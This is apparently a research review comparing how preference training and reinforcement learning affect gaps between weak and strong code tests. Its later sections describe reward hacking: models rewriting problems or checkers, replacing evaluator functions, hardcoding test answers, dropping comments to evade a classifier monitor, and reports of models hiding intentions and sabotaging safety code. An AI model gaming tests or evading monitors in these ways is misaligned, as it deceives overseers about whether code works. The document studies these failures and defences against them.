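The preference-training scores come from *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* by Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026). They studied whether feedback on single functions works better than feedback on whole programs, and trained models with DPO and KTO for comparison. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

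Each model wrote eight candidate programs per problem for APPS and TACO, two large collections of programming problems, by filling in the bodies of functions whose names and descriptions were given. The researchers used the datasets' own tests to label each candidate as passing or failing, and kept at most one of each per problem. DPO trained the model to prefer the passing candidate to the failing one, while KTO used them as separate examples. For the Qwen models, the researchers also added checked reference solutions as good examples. Training made one pass through this fixed data.

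The reinforcement learning scores come from *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026), which used a subset of the OpenCode-Instruct dataset. The reward combined unit-test results with a score for matching data-flow graphs, which show roughly which values feed into which computations. Each table cell gives the weak-test score, then the strong-test score, in percent. Changes are relative to the untrained model in the same evaluation.

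| Model | Training | Data | HumanEval / HumanEval+ | Gap (change) | MBPP / MBPP+ | Gap (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | none | – | 68.9 / 60.4 | 8.5 | 66.4 / 55.6 | 10.8 |
| | DPO | APPS, TACO | 69.5 / 61.0 | 8.5 (0.0) | 66.4 / 56.3 | 10.1 (−0.7) |
| | KTO | APPS, TACO | 70.1 / 61.0 | 9.1 (+0.6) | 64.8 / 54.2 | 10.6 (−0.2) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | none | – | 86.0 / 79.9 | 6.1 | 74.1 / 61.9 | 12.2 |
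| | DPO | APPS, TACO | 85.4 / 81.1 | 4.3 (−1.8) | 74.1 / 63.0 | 11.1 (−1.1) |
| | KTO | APPS, TACO | 87.8 / 83.5 | 4.3 (−1.8) | 74.1 / 62.4 | 11.7 (−0.5) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | none | – | 79.9 / 71.3 | 8.6 | 74.6 / 64.0 | 10.6 |
| | DPO | APPS, TACO | 79.9 / 72.6 | 7.3 (−1.3) | 74.9 / 64.3 | 10.6 (0.0) |
| | KTO | APPS, TACO | 79.3 / 72.6 | 6.7 (−1.9) | 74.9 / 64.0 | 10.9 (+0.3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | – | 81.1 / 76.8 | 4.3 | 83.9 / 70.4 | 13.5 |
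| | DPO | APPS, TACO | 81.7 / 76.8 | 4.9 (+0.6) | 84.4 / 70.6 | 13.8 (+0.3) |
| | KTO | APPS, TACO | 82.3 / 78.0 | 4.3 (0.0) | 84.7 / 70.9 | 13.8 (+0.3) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct (separate evaluation) | none | – | – | – | 46.0 / 41.3 | 4.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning | OpenCode-Instruct | – | – | 65.3 / 55.6 | 9.7 (+5.0) |

The gap hardly changes under DPO and KTO. Out of sixteen comparisons (four models, two methods, two benchmarks), it narrows in eight, stays the same in three and widens in five. When the percentages are converted back into tasks, each widening is a single task, and the narrowings range from one task to four. The largest narrowing is for the 3B model trained with DPO. It passed the original tests on 280 MBPP tasks both before and after training, while the number of tasks on which it passed the added tests rose from 234 to 238.

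Nechnech and colleagues repeated one of these runs, KTO on the 3B model, with three random seeds. The scores averaged 87.2 and 82.7 on the HumanEval pair and 74.3 and 62.8 on the MBPP pair. The average gaps were 4.5 and 11.5 points, down from 6.1 and 12.2 before training, so the narrowing on this model was not due to a single seed. They did not repeat the DPO runs.

These models had already been trained extensively, and the additional DPO changed their HumanEval scores by at most one task. With so small a change, we can't tell what would happen to the gap if DPO raised the pass rate by twenty points, so we can't conclude that preference training is safe against weak tests.

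Heavier preference training produces larger changes, but they are no more consistent in direction. Nechnech and colleagues also trained models on 59,000 pairs with Target-DPO, which concentrates the loss on the parts of a program that a debugging step changed. It narrowed the HumanEval gap by 3.0 points on the 1.5B model and 2.5 on DeepSeek-Coder, but widened it by 1.2 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four of that model's scores fell, including MBPP, which dropped from 83.9% to 79.6%.

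The training data for these runs included incorrect programs that passed the dataset's tests. In one scheduling problem, a program passed every test even though one of its functions omitted the number of tasks when taking a maximum, and so returned too small an answer on some inputs. DPO and outcome-only KTO treat such a program as a good example. Nechnech and colleagues counted between 1,194 and 1,428 cases per training set in which a program passed but one of its functions failed its own tests. Some of these programs may be correct, because a function can fail on inputs that the rest of the program never gives it. Penalising the faulty functions raised scores on harder benchmarks, but the 3B model's HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores were exactly the same as with KTO.

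### The reinforcement learning row

In the last row, the gap more than doubles, from 4.7 to 9.7 points. Part of the increase follows from the higher pass rate. At the pre-training accepted-error share of 10.2%, a pass rate of 65.3% would give a gap of 6.7 points. The remaining 3.0 points come from the rise in that share to 14.9%. Taken at face value, this is what one would expect if reinforcement learning made the model more prone to errors that the weak tests miss.

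But the starting score is suspiciously low. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, scored 46.0% on MBPP here, but 66.4% in the first row of the table and 69.2% in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026). The scores after reinforcement learning, 65.3% and 55.6%, are very close to what Nechnech and colleagues measured without further training. The most likely explanation is that the two papers used different prompts or different methods of extracting code from the model's answers, and that much of the training gain came from learning to answer in the expected form. If so, the gap widened because the evaluation began to count programs the model could already write, with the bugs they already had. Other explanations are possible, but the row is weak evidence that reinforcement learning changed how carefully the model programs.

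Other reinforcement learning papers report gains on the strong tests too. *ACECODER* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained more than three points on the Plus versions after training with REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO. In *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026), a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B raised the HumanEval+ score from 54.5% at step 10 to 70.2% at step 190. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning improves only the weak-test score. They don't show how the gap changed, because it could widen or narrow while both scores rise. *Skip What You Can Predict* gives no HumanEval score for comparison, and the credit-assignment paper reports its main results only on the weak tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

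In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO on 27,000 programming problems. They also report scores on HumanEval but not HumanEval+. Their results are still useful because the score on HumanEval, the weaker test, fell every time.

| Model | HumanEval before → after GRPO | LeetCode before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 88.4 → 87.2 | 50.6 → 60.0 |
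| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.9 → 59.8 | 12.8 → 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 70.1 → 65.2 | 17.8 → 17.8 |

GRPO on contest problems does not inflate every weak-test score. The gap can also narrow without the model improving, as the LLaMA row shows. If that model's accepted-error share had stayed at 10%, its benchmark gap would still have shrunk from 6.9 points to 6.0 because it failed more tasks.

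### What survives in the table

Rows can reasonably be compared only within one evaluation. The same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, scores 84.8% on HumanEval in the credit-assignment paper and 88.4% in Jiang and colleagues' evaluation, a difference of six tasks. That difference is larger than any change in the gap under DPO or KTO. The training data, amount of training and rewards also differ, and the single reinforcement learning run has no matching preference-trained model.

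Contamination is a further problem. HumanEval and MBPP are old and public, and a model that has memorised a correct solution passes the weak and strong tests alike. This raises both scores and narrows the gap without any gain in care. If the untrained model already knows many solutions, fewer tasks remain on which training could widen the gap. (With 164 tasks, sampling error is also large, which matters for the design of a better experiment.)

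The table supports only the modest conclusion that light DPO or KTO on already well-trained models leaves the benchmark gap roughly unchanged. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning widens the gap more, because the only row that could show this starts from a doubtful baseline. It also doesn't show that the two methods are equally unlikely to widen the gap.

### GRPO on public tests, judged by fuller tests

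*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to measuring the test gap itself, because the weak tests determined the reward. The researchers trained models on the same problems they used to evaluate them. Each LiveCodeBench problem has some public tests, and the full suite also contains hidden ones. In one condition, GRPO gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed all the public tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers used the full suite only for evaluation.

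They compared this with rewards that need no test answers. The model generated ten inputs per problem, and the researchers ran its sixteen programs on these and on the examples in the problem statement. Each program's *agreement score* was the fraction of inputs on which its output matched the most common output, which the researchers did not check for correctness.

Three methods used this score. Plain GRPO used it as the reward. A negative-only method, NSR, penalised programs with scores below one half and ignored the rest. The researchers' own method, ERPO, computed GRPO advantages but set them to zero for the better half of each group, so it mostly lowered the probability of programs that disagreed with the others. ERPO also penalised the model when its choice of tokens became too random. The table gives results on the full tests.

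| Training signal | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Qwen3-4B pass@16 | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | Qwen3-8B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO, public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.1 |
| GRPO, agreement | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| NSR, agreement | 25.7 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 39.4 |
| ERPO, agreement | 36.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 50.9 |

Training the 4B model with GRPO on public tests raised its pass@1 by 7.8 points but its pass@16 by only 1.0. Results were similar across three independent runs, with a pass@1 of 33.5% (standard deviation 0.3) and a pass@16 of 35.6% (0.5). With 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 36.6% of the problems and the untrained model 40.1%. Training made the 4B model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it no longer solved some that it had rarely solved before. The 8B model did not show this loss at 256 samples, solving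 40.6% of the problems after training and 40.0% before.

Very little of the improvement carried over to new problems. On three other benchmarks, the 4B model's average pass@1 rose from 13.8% to 14.3%, and the 8B model's from 14.6% to 15.8%. Xu, Chen and colleagues interpret the small pass@16 gains and weak transfer as signs of reward hacking, but both could also occur if a model learned solutions to particular problems and its attempts became less varied. A program that games the public tests should fail the hidden ones, yet the pass rate on the full suite rose by almost eight points. Some gaming may still have occurred, but the paper does not report the public-test pass rates before and after training that are needed to check. The gap between public-test and full-suite performance widened only if the public-test pass rate rose by more than the full-suite rate did.

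A perfect agreement score was weak evidence that a program was correct. Among programs with a perfect score, 44.2% of the 4B model's and 51.9% of the 8B model's failed the hidden tests. These are accepted-error shares if a perfect score counts as acceptance. A low score was much more reliable evidence of failure, since about 92% of the 4B model's programs that scored one half or less failed.

One of the problems asks for the sum 1 + N + N² + … + N^M, or "inf" if the sum is above a billion. All sixteen programs gave the same output on each of the ten invented inputs. But when N = 2 and M = 29, the sum is 1,073,741,823, and two of the programs printed that number instead of "inf". These bugs look unintentional, and the group gave GRPO no training signal because all sixteen programs had the same reward.

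Agreement between programs is mostly useful for deciding which ones to reject. Plain GRPO also uses it to decide which ones to reinforce, and on the 4B model it gained 1.8 points of pass@1 but lost 3.5 points of pass@16. ERPO used the same scores without reinforcing the top half of programs, and gained 10.7 points of pass@1 and 11.9 points of pass@16. ERPO's pass@1 reached 29.8% when it ignored only the top 10% of programs and 36.9% when it ignored the top 25%.

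Penalties alone aren't enough, since NSR's outputs became more and more random and training eventually collapsed. The findings may carry over to weak unit tests, where passing is also less informative than failing. But Xu, Chen and colleagues did not try the masked update with public tests, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain. Standard DPO doesn't avoid the problem either, because every pair needs an approved program.

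### Credit for partly working programs

With all-or-nothing rewards, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a hard problem when every program fails, so some developers reward the fraction of tests passed instead. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in four settings, holding everything else constant. They trained three models with GRPO and also trained one of the three with RLOO. RLOO compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation.

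Partial credit sped up early progress in the main GRPO setting but gave no dependable gain by the end. Averaged over the two sets of new problems, it changed pass@1 by +0.3, −0.2, −2.2 and −0.1 points, and it lowered pass@16 by 1.7 to 2.3 points in every comparison. Giving more weight to difficult tests did not help, and neither did switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

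The reward did appear to supply more information. In the groups that produced any learning signal, 47.2% of programs had a score strictly between 0 and 1. To test whether this signal favoured correct solutions, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every program in the group had failed, found a correct solution to each with a stronger model, and measured whether one small training step made that solution more likely. On average, the step barely changed its likelihood, because some programs in a group pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

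DeepSeek-R1, a language model, then sorted the failed programs. It labelled a program helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small repair, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on a rule that happened to fit the tests. In 36.5% of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, training would have reinforced a harmful program while discouraging a helpful one. These percentages depend on the model's judgement, but the examples show the problem clearly. In one task, the program must compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that relied on dividing very large integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and received a larger advantage than a program closer to the efficient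 solution.

The number of tests a program passes is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to being correct. Li and colleagues did not measure the test gap, but there is reason to expect that partial credit makes test gaming easier to learn. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program that lists expected answers gets nothing until it has all of them. With partial credit, it receives 0.4 for listing four answers out of ten, so the model can learn the trick one test at a time. Preference training has the same weakness if developers rank failed programs by the number of tests passed. In the grid example, they would mark the brute-force program as preferred and the more promising one as rejected.

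## What does reinforcement learning do when a task offers a shortcut?

Some researchers have built tasks that, unlike the benchmark problems in the previous section, have a deliberate weakness, such as a test that the model can rewrite. They trained models on these tasks and measured correctness with a more reliable check that played no part in the reward, so cheating shows up as a large difference between reward and correctness. These experiments can show when reinforcement learning widens the test gap, but not whether DPO would have widened it less, because none of them included a model trained with DPO.

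### An arithmetic task with two editable files

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task from the Countdown number game. The model gets several numbers and must combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. One Python file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second holds a function that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can also change the problem or the check.

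The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned files pass the returned check, and 0 otherwise. The *true reward* is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues trained on the proxy reward, plus a basic reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for evaluation. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it earned the proxy reward but not the true one.

The original check is exact, so a wrong answer can pass only if the model has altered a file. Every wrong answer that passes is therefore a case of test gaming, which most code benchmarks can't separate this clearly from ordinary bugs. As a share of all answers, the hacking rate is nearly equal to the test gap, with the original check as the held-out test.

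Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO, with eight answers per problem, to train eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the same loophole was available throughout training. Size and family don't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B were among those six.

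Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the problem into one it had an answer for. In one printed example, it tried several combinations, failed, suggested the problem may contain an error, and substituted a target it could reach. In both models, the cheating began after the true reward stopped rising.

### A few bad examples in earlier training

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before starting reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 solutions and, as is common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the check. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated on problems it couldn't solve, without being asked to. These answers also passed, and made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

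After supervised fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never cheated, but some began to cheat often under GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone, started within 100 steps, and their cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems with greedy decoding and 85.0% with random sampling. The true reward of both models fell as cheating increased, so they lost an ability they had before.

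Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test that explanation.

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare shortcut when the other attempts fail, but only if the model writes the shortcut at least occasionally. A few examples in the earlier data can be enough to make it do so. The examples also seem to have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always replaced the check, which was one of o4-mini's methods, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, never replaced it.

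For Llama-3.2-3B at least, the share of cheats in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on datasets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and then ran GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with each dataset, though more slowly with fewer cheats. The 5% dataset contained only 100 cheats. The full dataset contained almost twice as many, but also far more good solutions, and the same model had stayed below 20% after training on it.

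With the smallest share of cheats, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B ended at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%. With the larger shares, both reached 45% to 52%. The 19% is odd because what appears to be the same model had reached 60% with no bad examples. The 1,900 honest solutions may have taught it enough arithmetic that it needed the shortcut less often.

Removing the cheats from the original dataset prevented the problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the same reinforcement learning and loophole, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition tested on that model. This is strong evidence that the bad examples caused the cheating in this model. Filtering requires a reliable check of correctness other than the visible test, which all the bad examples had passed. It also can't guarantee that a model won't cheat, because two models had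 discovered the loophole without any examples.

### From arithmetic to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, reviewed each program alongside both sets of tests and flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values chosen to pass them. The *judged cheating rate* below is the number of flagged programs divided by the number that passed the visible tests.

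On HumanEval, this rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These increases combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-8B results better isolate the effect of reinforcement learning: the rate was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO. The final rates on LeetCode were lower, between 10% and 14%.

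None of these percentages measures the gap between visible-test and held-out performance, because they exclude ordinary bugs and may include a few correct programs that the judge flagged. If Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed the visible tests on 80% of problems, for instance, a judged cheating rate of 41% would account for up to 33 points of the gap, and ordinary bugs would add to that.

The judge is also imperfect. Khalifa and colleagues compared its labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models and benchmarks. On HumanEval, the judge and the humans agreed on 80% of the programs sampled from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training and 96% of those sampled after. The starting rate of 4% is therefore uncertain, but the rise to 41% is too large to dismiss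 as judging error.

During training, these models had learned to alter the files, but on HumanEval they copied answers from the visible tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models carried over a general tendency to exploit the reward, rather than a particular trick. The prompt may also have contributed to the cheating, because its wording closely followed the Countdown prompt. In both, the model was given two files to return and told that only a passing test would earn reward. A model might cheat less on the same problem in a different format.

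### A shortcut that nobody demonstrated

In another experiment, a model learned to cheat in every run without any examples of cheating. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the program but did not say that the model could replace it. If the model's answer defined a function with the same name, the environment ran that function instead of the real one, so an answer could earn full reward without solving the problem.

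Before training, the model replaced the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Even at that rate, with 256 answers per training step, it would have made about 18 attempts in the first 80 steps. In all the runs without countermeasures, cheating became the dominant behaviour after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, at step 200, the model cheated in about 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the function. The researchers varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the model had not just memorised one name. Models trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

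The 79% is the share of all answers that were wrong but would have earned the reward, so it is close to a test gap. The result is also a clear case of online training finding a rare shortcut. An offline dataset with eight answers for each of the 992 problems would contain, on average, about seven attempts at the shortcut, some of them unsuccessful. It is unclear whether DPO would have learned the shortcut from so few examples.

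The wording of the prompt may also matter. When the researchers added that the function runs checks and raises an error if one fails, the hacking rate was only about 21%. That figure comes from a single run, so it could be due to chance.

### Ten runs of the same experiment

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much chance can matter. The paper is mainly about a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is taking a shortcut as it writes code. The researchers also rebuilt an earlier experiment based on MBPP, in which the prompt shows the model one test and hides the rest. A program earns 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO for 120 steps on 574 problems and evaluated it on 60 others, repeating the run with ten random seeds.

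Ten more runs used a penalty based on a *self-report probe*. The researchers added a question to the finished program, asking whether the model had responded truthfully, and supplied the answer "Yes" themselves. A simple classifier estimated the probability of cheating from the model's internal state at that answer. The penalty was ten times this probability, so a confident detection lowered the reward by far more than passing the visible test could raise it.

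For each model, the table gives the percentage of evaluation problems where it passed the visible test, then the percentage where it passed all tests. Jiang, Li and colleagues called a run "collapsed" if it passed fewer than 5% of visible tests, and "hacking" if the test gap exceeded 30 points. They called the rest "alive and honest", shortened here to "honest".

| Seed | Visible / all, no penalty | Label | Visible / all, with penalty | Label |
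|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3 / 1.7 | hacking | 55.0 / 38.3 | honest |
| 1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | collapsed | 41.7 / 23.3 | honest |
| 2 | 96.7 / 1.7 | hacking | 46.7 / 36.7 | honest |
| 3 | 93.3 / 1.7 | hacking | 46.7 / 38.3 | honest |
| 4 | 98.3 / 1.7 | hacking | 0.0 / 0.0 | collapsed |
| 5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | collapsed | 68.3 / 35.0 | hacking |
| 6 | 100.0 / 1.7 | hacking | 55.0 / 45.0 | honest |
| 7 | 100.0 / 1.7 | hacking | 91.7 / 6.7 | hacking |
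| 8 | 90.0 / 1.7 | hacking | 45.0 / 35.0 | honest |
| 9 | 8.3 / 0.0 | honest | 51.7 / 26.7 | honest |

Without the penalty, seven models passed at least 90% of the visible tests but solved only one of the 60 problems completely. Two collapsed. Seed 9 counts as honest only because it passed the visible test on just five problems, and it didn't pass all the tests on any problem.

With the penalty, seven runs were honest, two hacked and one collapsed. The average test gap was 22 points, compared with 67 without it, and the average pass rate on all tests was 28.5%, compared with 1.2%. Each condition had only ten runs, though. If the penalty had no effect on hacking, a difference at least as large as seven hacked runs without it and two with it would occur about 7% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

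The labels also separate some runs that are similar. With the penalty, seed 5 counts as hacking and seed 9 as honest, because their gaps of 33 and 25 points fall on either side of the limit. Their accepted-error shares are almost identical, at 49% and 48%. With a single visible test, many of these errors could be ordinary bugs rather than hacking.

These figures are all from the end of training. The untrained model seems unlikely to have already had a gap of around 90 points, but without a starting measurement we can't say how much training added.

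The deduction for length may have encouraged hacking. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even the 0.006 deducted for 200 extra characters can matter as much as a large difference in reward. If all eight programs in a group pass, four with 100 characters and four with 300, their rewards are 0.997 and 0.991, and their advantages are +1 and −1. Once every program passes the visible test, training favours the shortest, and a program that handles only one test can be very short. Jiang, Li and colleagues did not run the experiment without this deduction, so its effect is unknown.

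### Access and permission

In their main training experiments, Jiang, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and problems from programming competitions. The model could read the visible tests but not change them, and had up to three turns, with feedback after a failed one. After GRPO without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheating, according to a GPT-5.4 judge. (Two tables in the paper disagree about one setting, giving 85.1% and 93.4%.)

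The prompt greatly limits what we can conclude from these results. The researchers told the model that recognising the example inputs and printing their expected outputs would count as success, so a model that did this was following its instructions. When they removed this permission, the untrained model took a shortcut in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, down from about 22%. They did not repeat the reinforcement learning with the stricter prompt, so we don't know whether GRPO would have made the rarer shortcut just as common.

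Permission mattered much less when the model could edit the tests. The untrained model took a shortcut in 16.3% of attempts when the prompt told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary, and in 19.5% without that phrase. Most of these shortcuts were changes to the test file. Write access seems to have led to this behavior even without explicit encouragement.

Khalifa and colleagues cite similar behavior in much larger models. They report that OpenAI researchers gave a reasoning model access to both the code and the tests. The model first cheated openly, for example by rewriting grading scripts, and under stronger optimisation learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. They also cite work in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Khalifa and colleagues describe the models' behavior in these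 cases but don't report a gap between visible-test and held-out performance.

### What the penalties had to overcome

All three groups tried to prevent cheating during reinforcement learning. The obvious method is to reduce the reward when a monitor detects cheating. The size of penalty needed depends on what the model can do on the problem besides cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues tested cheating penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on the contaminated data. Even with the largest penalty, a response that cheated earned 0.25, more than one that failed without cheating. But all three penalties brought the hacking rate below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the true reward continued to improve.

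GRPO's group comparison helps explain this. Suppose that, of eight answers, two are correct and receive a reward of 1, three cheat and receive 0.25, and three fail and receive 0. The average reward is 0.34, so the cheating answers are below average and become less likely. But if three cheat, five fail and none is correct, the cheating answers have an advantage of +1.29. The advantage would be the same without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in reward. A mild penalty therefore works only on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

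The same weakness affects monitors that miss some of the cheating. In the LeetCode experiment, a correct answer earned 3 points and the right format another 0.5. The penalty for a detected cheat was 3 points, which left it with 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. The researchers made one monitor wrong 10% of the time, so one cheat in ten escaped detection and earned 3.5. Cheating therefore earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. Cheating became dominant in one of three runs with this monitor.

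With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalizing flagged answers reduced the LeetCode model's cheating rate to about 0%. *Screening*, which removes flagged answers from training without penalizing them, left a rate of 0.9%. Both methods produced models that solved more new problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Developers rarely have such a monitor, and if they did, they could use it to check correctness in place of the weak tests.

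Imperfect monitors also helped, but they sometimes reduced performance. A probe of the model's internal activity was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalizing the answers it flagged kept cheating at 0% in all three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time, though it caught most of the cheating. Penalizing the answers it flagged still protected against cheating, but when those answers were screened out instead, the model learned to cheat in two of three runs. With either method, the models learned less about programming. Screening with a poor monitor can discard so many honest answers that the few remaining cheating ones dominate the training update.

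Changing the prompt was riskier. When Khalifa and colleagues told the model not to tamper with the test, hacking fell quickly, but the true reward settled near 40% with a mild instruction and dropped to zero with a strict one. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model to use the loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards. The model cheated almost all the time during training but almost never once the instruction was gone. The technique gave inconsistent results on LeetCode, where some models continued to cheat without the instruction. The prompt that best prevented cheating there also reduced performance the most.

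### Longer training can help or harm

HACKTRACE's own penalty multiplies the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. With weights of 2 and 10, cheating fell to 1–5% of the competition programs that passed the visible tests, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. With a weight of 0.5, cheats still made up 81% of passing programs over the first 120 steps. At that weight, cheats that passed had an average monitor score of 0.88, which left them a reward of 0.56, while failing programs earned about −0.08.

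Some of these runs included problems whose visible tests contained a deliberate error, so a program could pass only by cheating. Jiang, Li and colleagues extended several of these runs, and the outcome depended on the weight. With a weight of 1, the cheating share averaged about 30% over the first 120 steps, but had fallen to 7% at step 120 and was zero between steps 260 and 360. With a weight of 0.5, the share was 84% at step 120 and averaged 95% between steps 140 and 240.

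A strong penalty can also destroy useful behavior over time. On problems with correct tests, one version of the self-report probe with a weight of 10 increasingly penalized honest programs too. After 120 steps, 41% of the models' attempts contained no program at all, and by step 360, 90% did. The cheating had disappeared, but honest solutions had also fallen from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%. A test gap near zero can therefore occur because a model has stopped writing programs. A version of the probe trained on more complete labels avoided this problem, and its models still solved 26% of problems honestly late in training.

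Models can also learn to avoid detection. A penalty based on a classifier that looked only at the words in the files worked fairly well at first. Cheats made up 5.6% of passing programs between steps 21 and 120, but later rose to 46%. The models had largely stopped writing comments in their cheating programs, and the classifier no longer recognised those programs. HACKTRACE's monitor, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of them.

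Even where the penalty stopped the test gaming, a gap remained between visible and hidden test results. With HACKTRACE's penalty at a weight of 2 or more, just under 30% of attempts passed the visible tests without gaming them, but only 16% to 17% of all attempts also passed the hidden tests. The remaining 9% to 12% were apparently real attempts that failed on some hidden case. Such programs were rarer without the penalty, because the model made fewer real attempts. With the gaming removed, they became the main source of the gap.

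## Can preference training teach test gaming from fixed data?

The models that learned to cheat under GRPO found the shortcut among their own answers, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset can reinforce only the shortcuts already in its pairs. Most research on DPO for code dates from 2024, used small models that are now well out of date, and did not look for gaming, but it shows what happens when the tests used to build the pairs are few, wrong or written by a model.

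### How a gaming program becomes the preferred answer

Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the prompt shows four tests. One program stores the four test lists with their answers and returns the stored answer when its input matches. Another sorts the list in ascending order and returns the second number from the end. For [5, 5, 4], which is one of the tests, it returns 5 instead of 4. The first program therefore passes all four tests, and the second passes three. On new lists, the second program is right whenever the largest number appears only once, while the first almost always fails.

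The pipeline records only that one program passed and the other failed, so the gaming program becomes the preferred answer. Each training step then raises its probability relative to the sorting program's, and this pressure weakens slowly. With β = 0.1, the pressure falls to about a quarter of its initial strength only after the odds of the gaming program against the sorting program have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

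The rule for choosing pairs can also make gaming more common in the dataset than it was in the model's answers. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, sampled eight programs per problem and kept one random pair, with one program that passed and one that failed. Normally, a problem that the model can't solve drops out of the dataset because all eight programs fail. If one of those programs games the tests, the problem stays in, and the gaming program is always the preferred one.

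Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and games the tests in 1% of its attempts. On 600 of the problems, half of its attempts are honest successes, and it never succeeds honestly on the other 400. A gaming program would then be the preferred answer in about 12 pairs from the first group and 31 from the second, which is 43 of roughly 630 pairs, or 7%.

A model can hardly hardcode the expected answers if it never sees the tests. *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) used task descriptions from MBPP that contained no tests. It sampled 100 programs for each of 384 problems and used MBPP's few tests to sort them into passed and failed. In such data, incorrect programs that pass should mostly contain accidental bugs.

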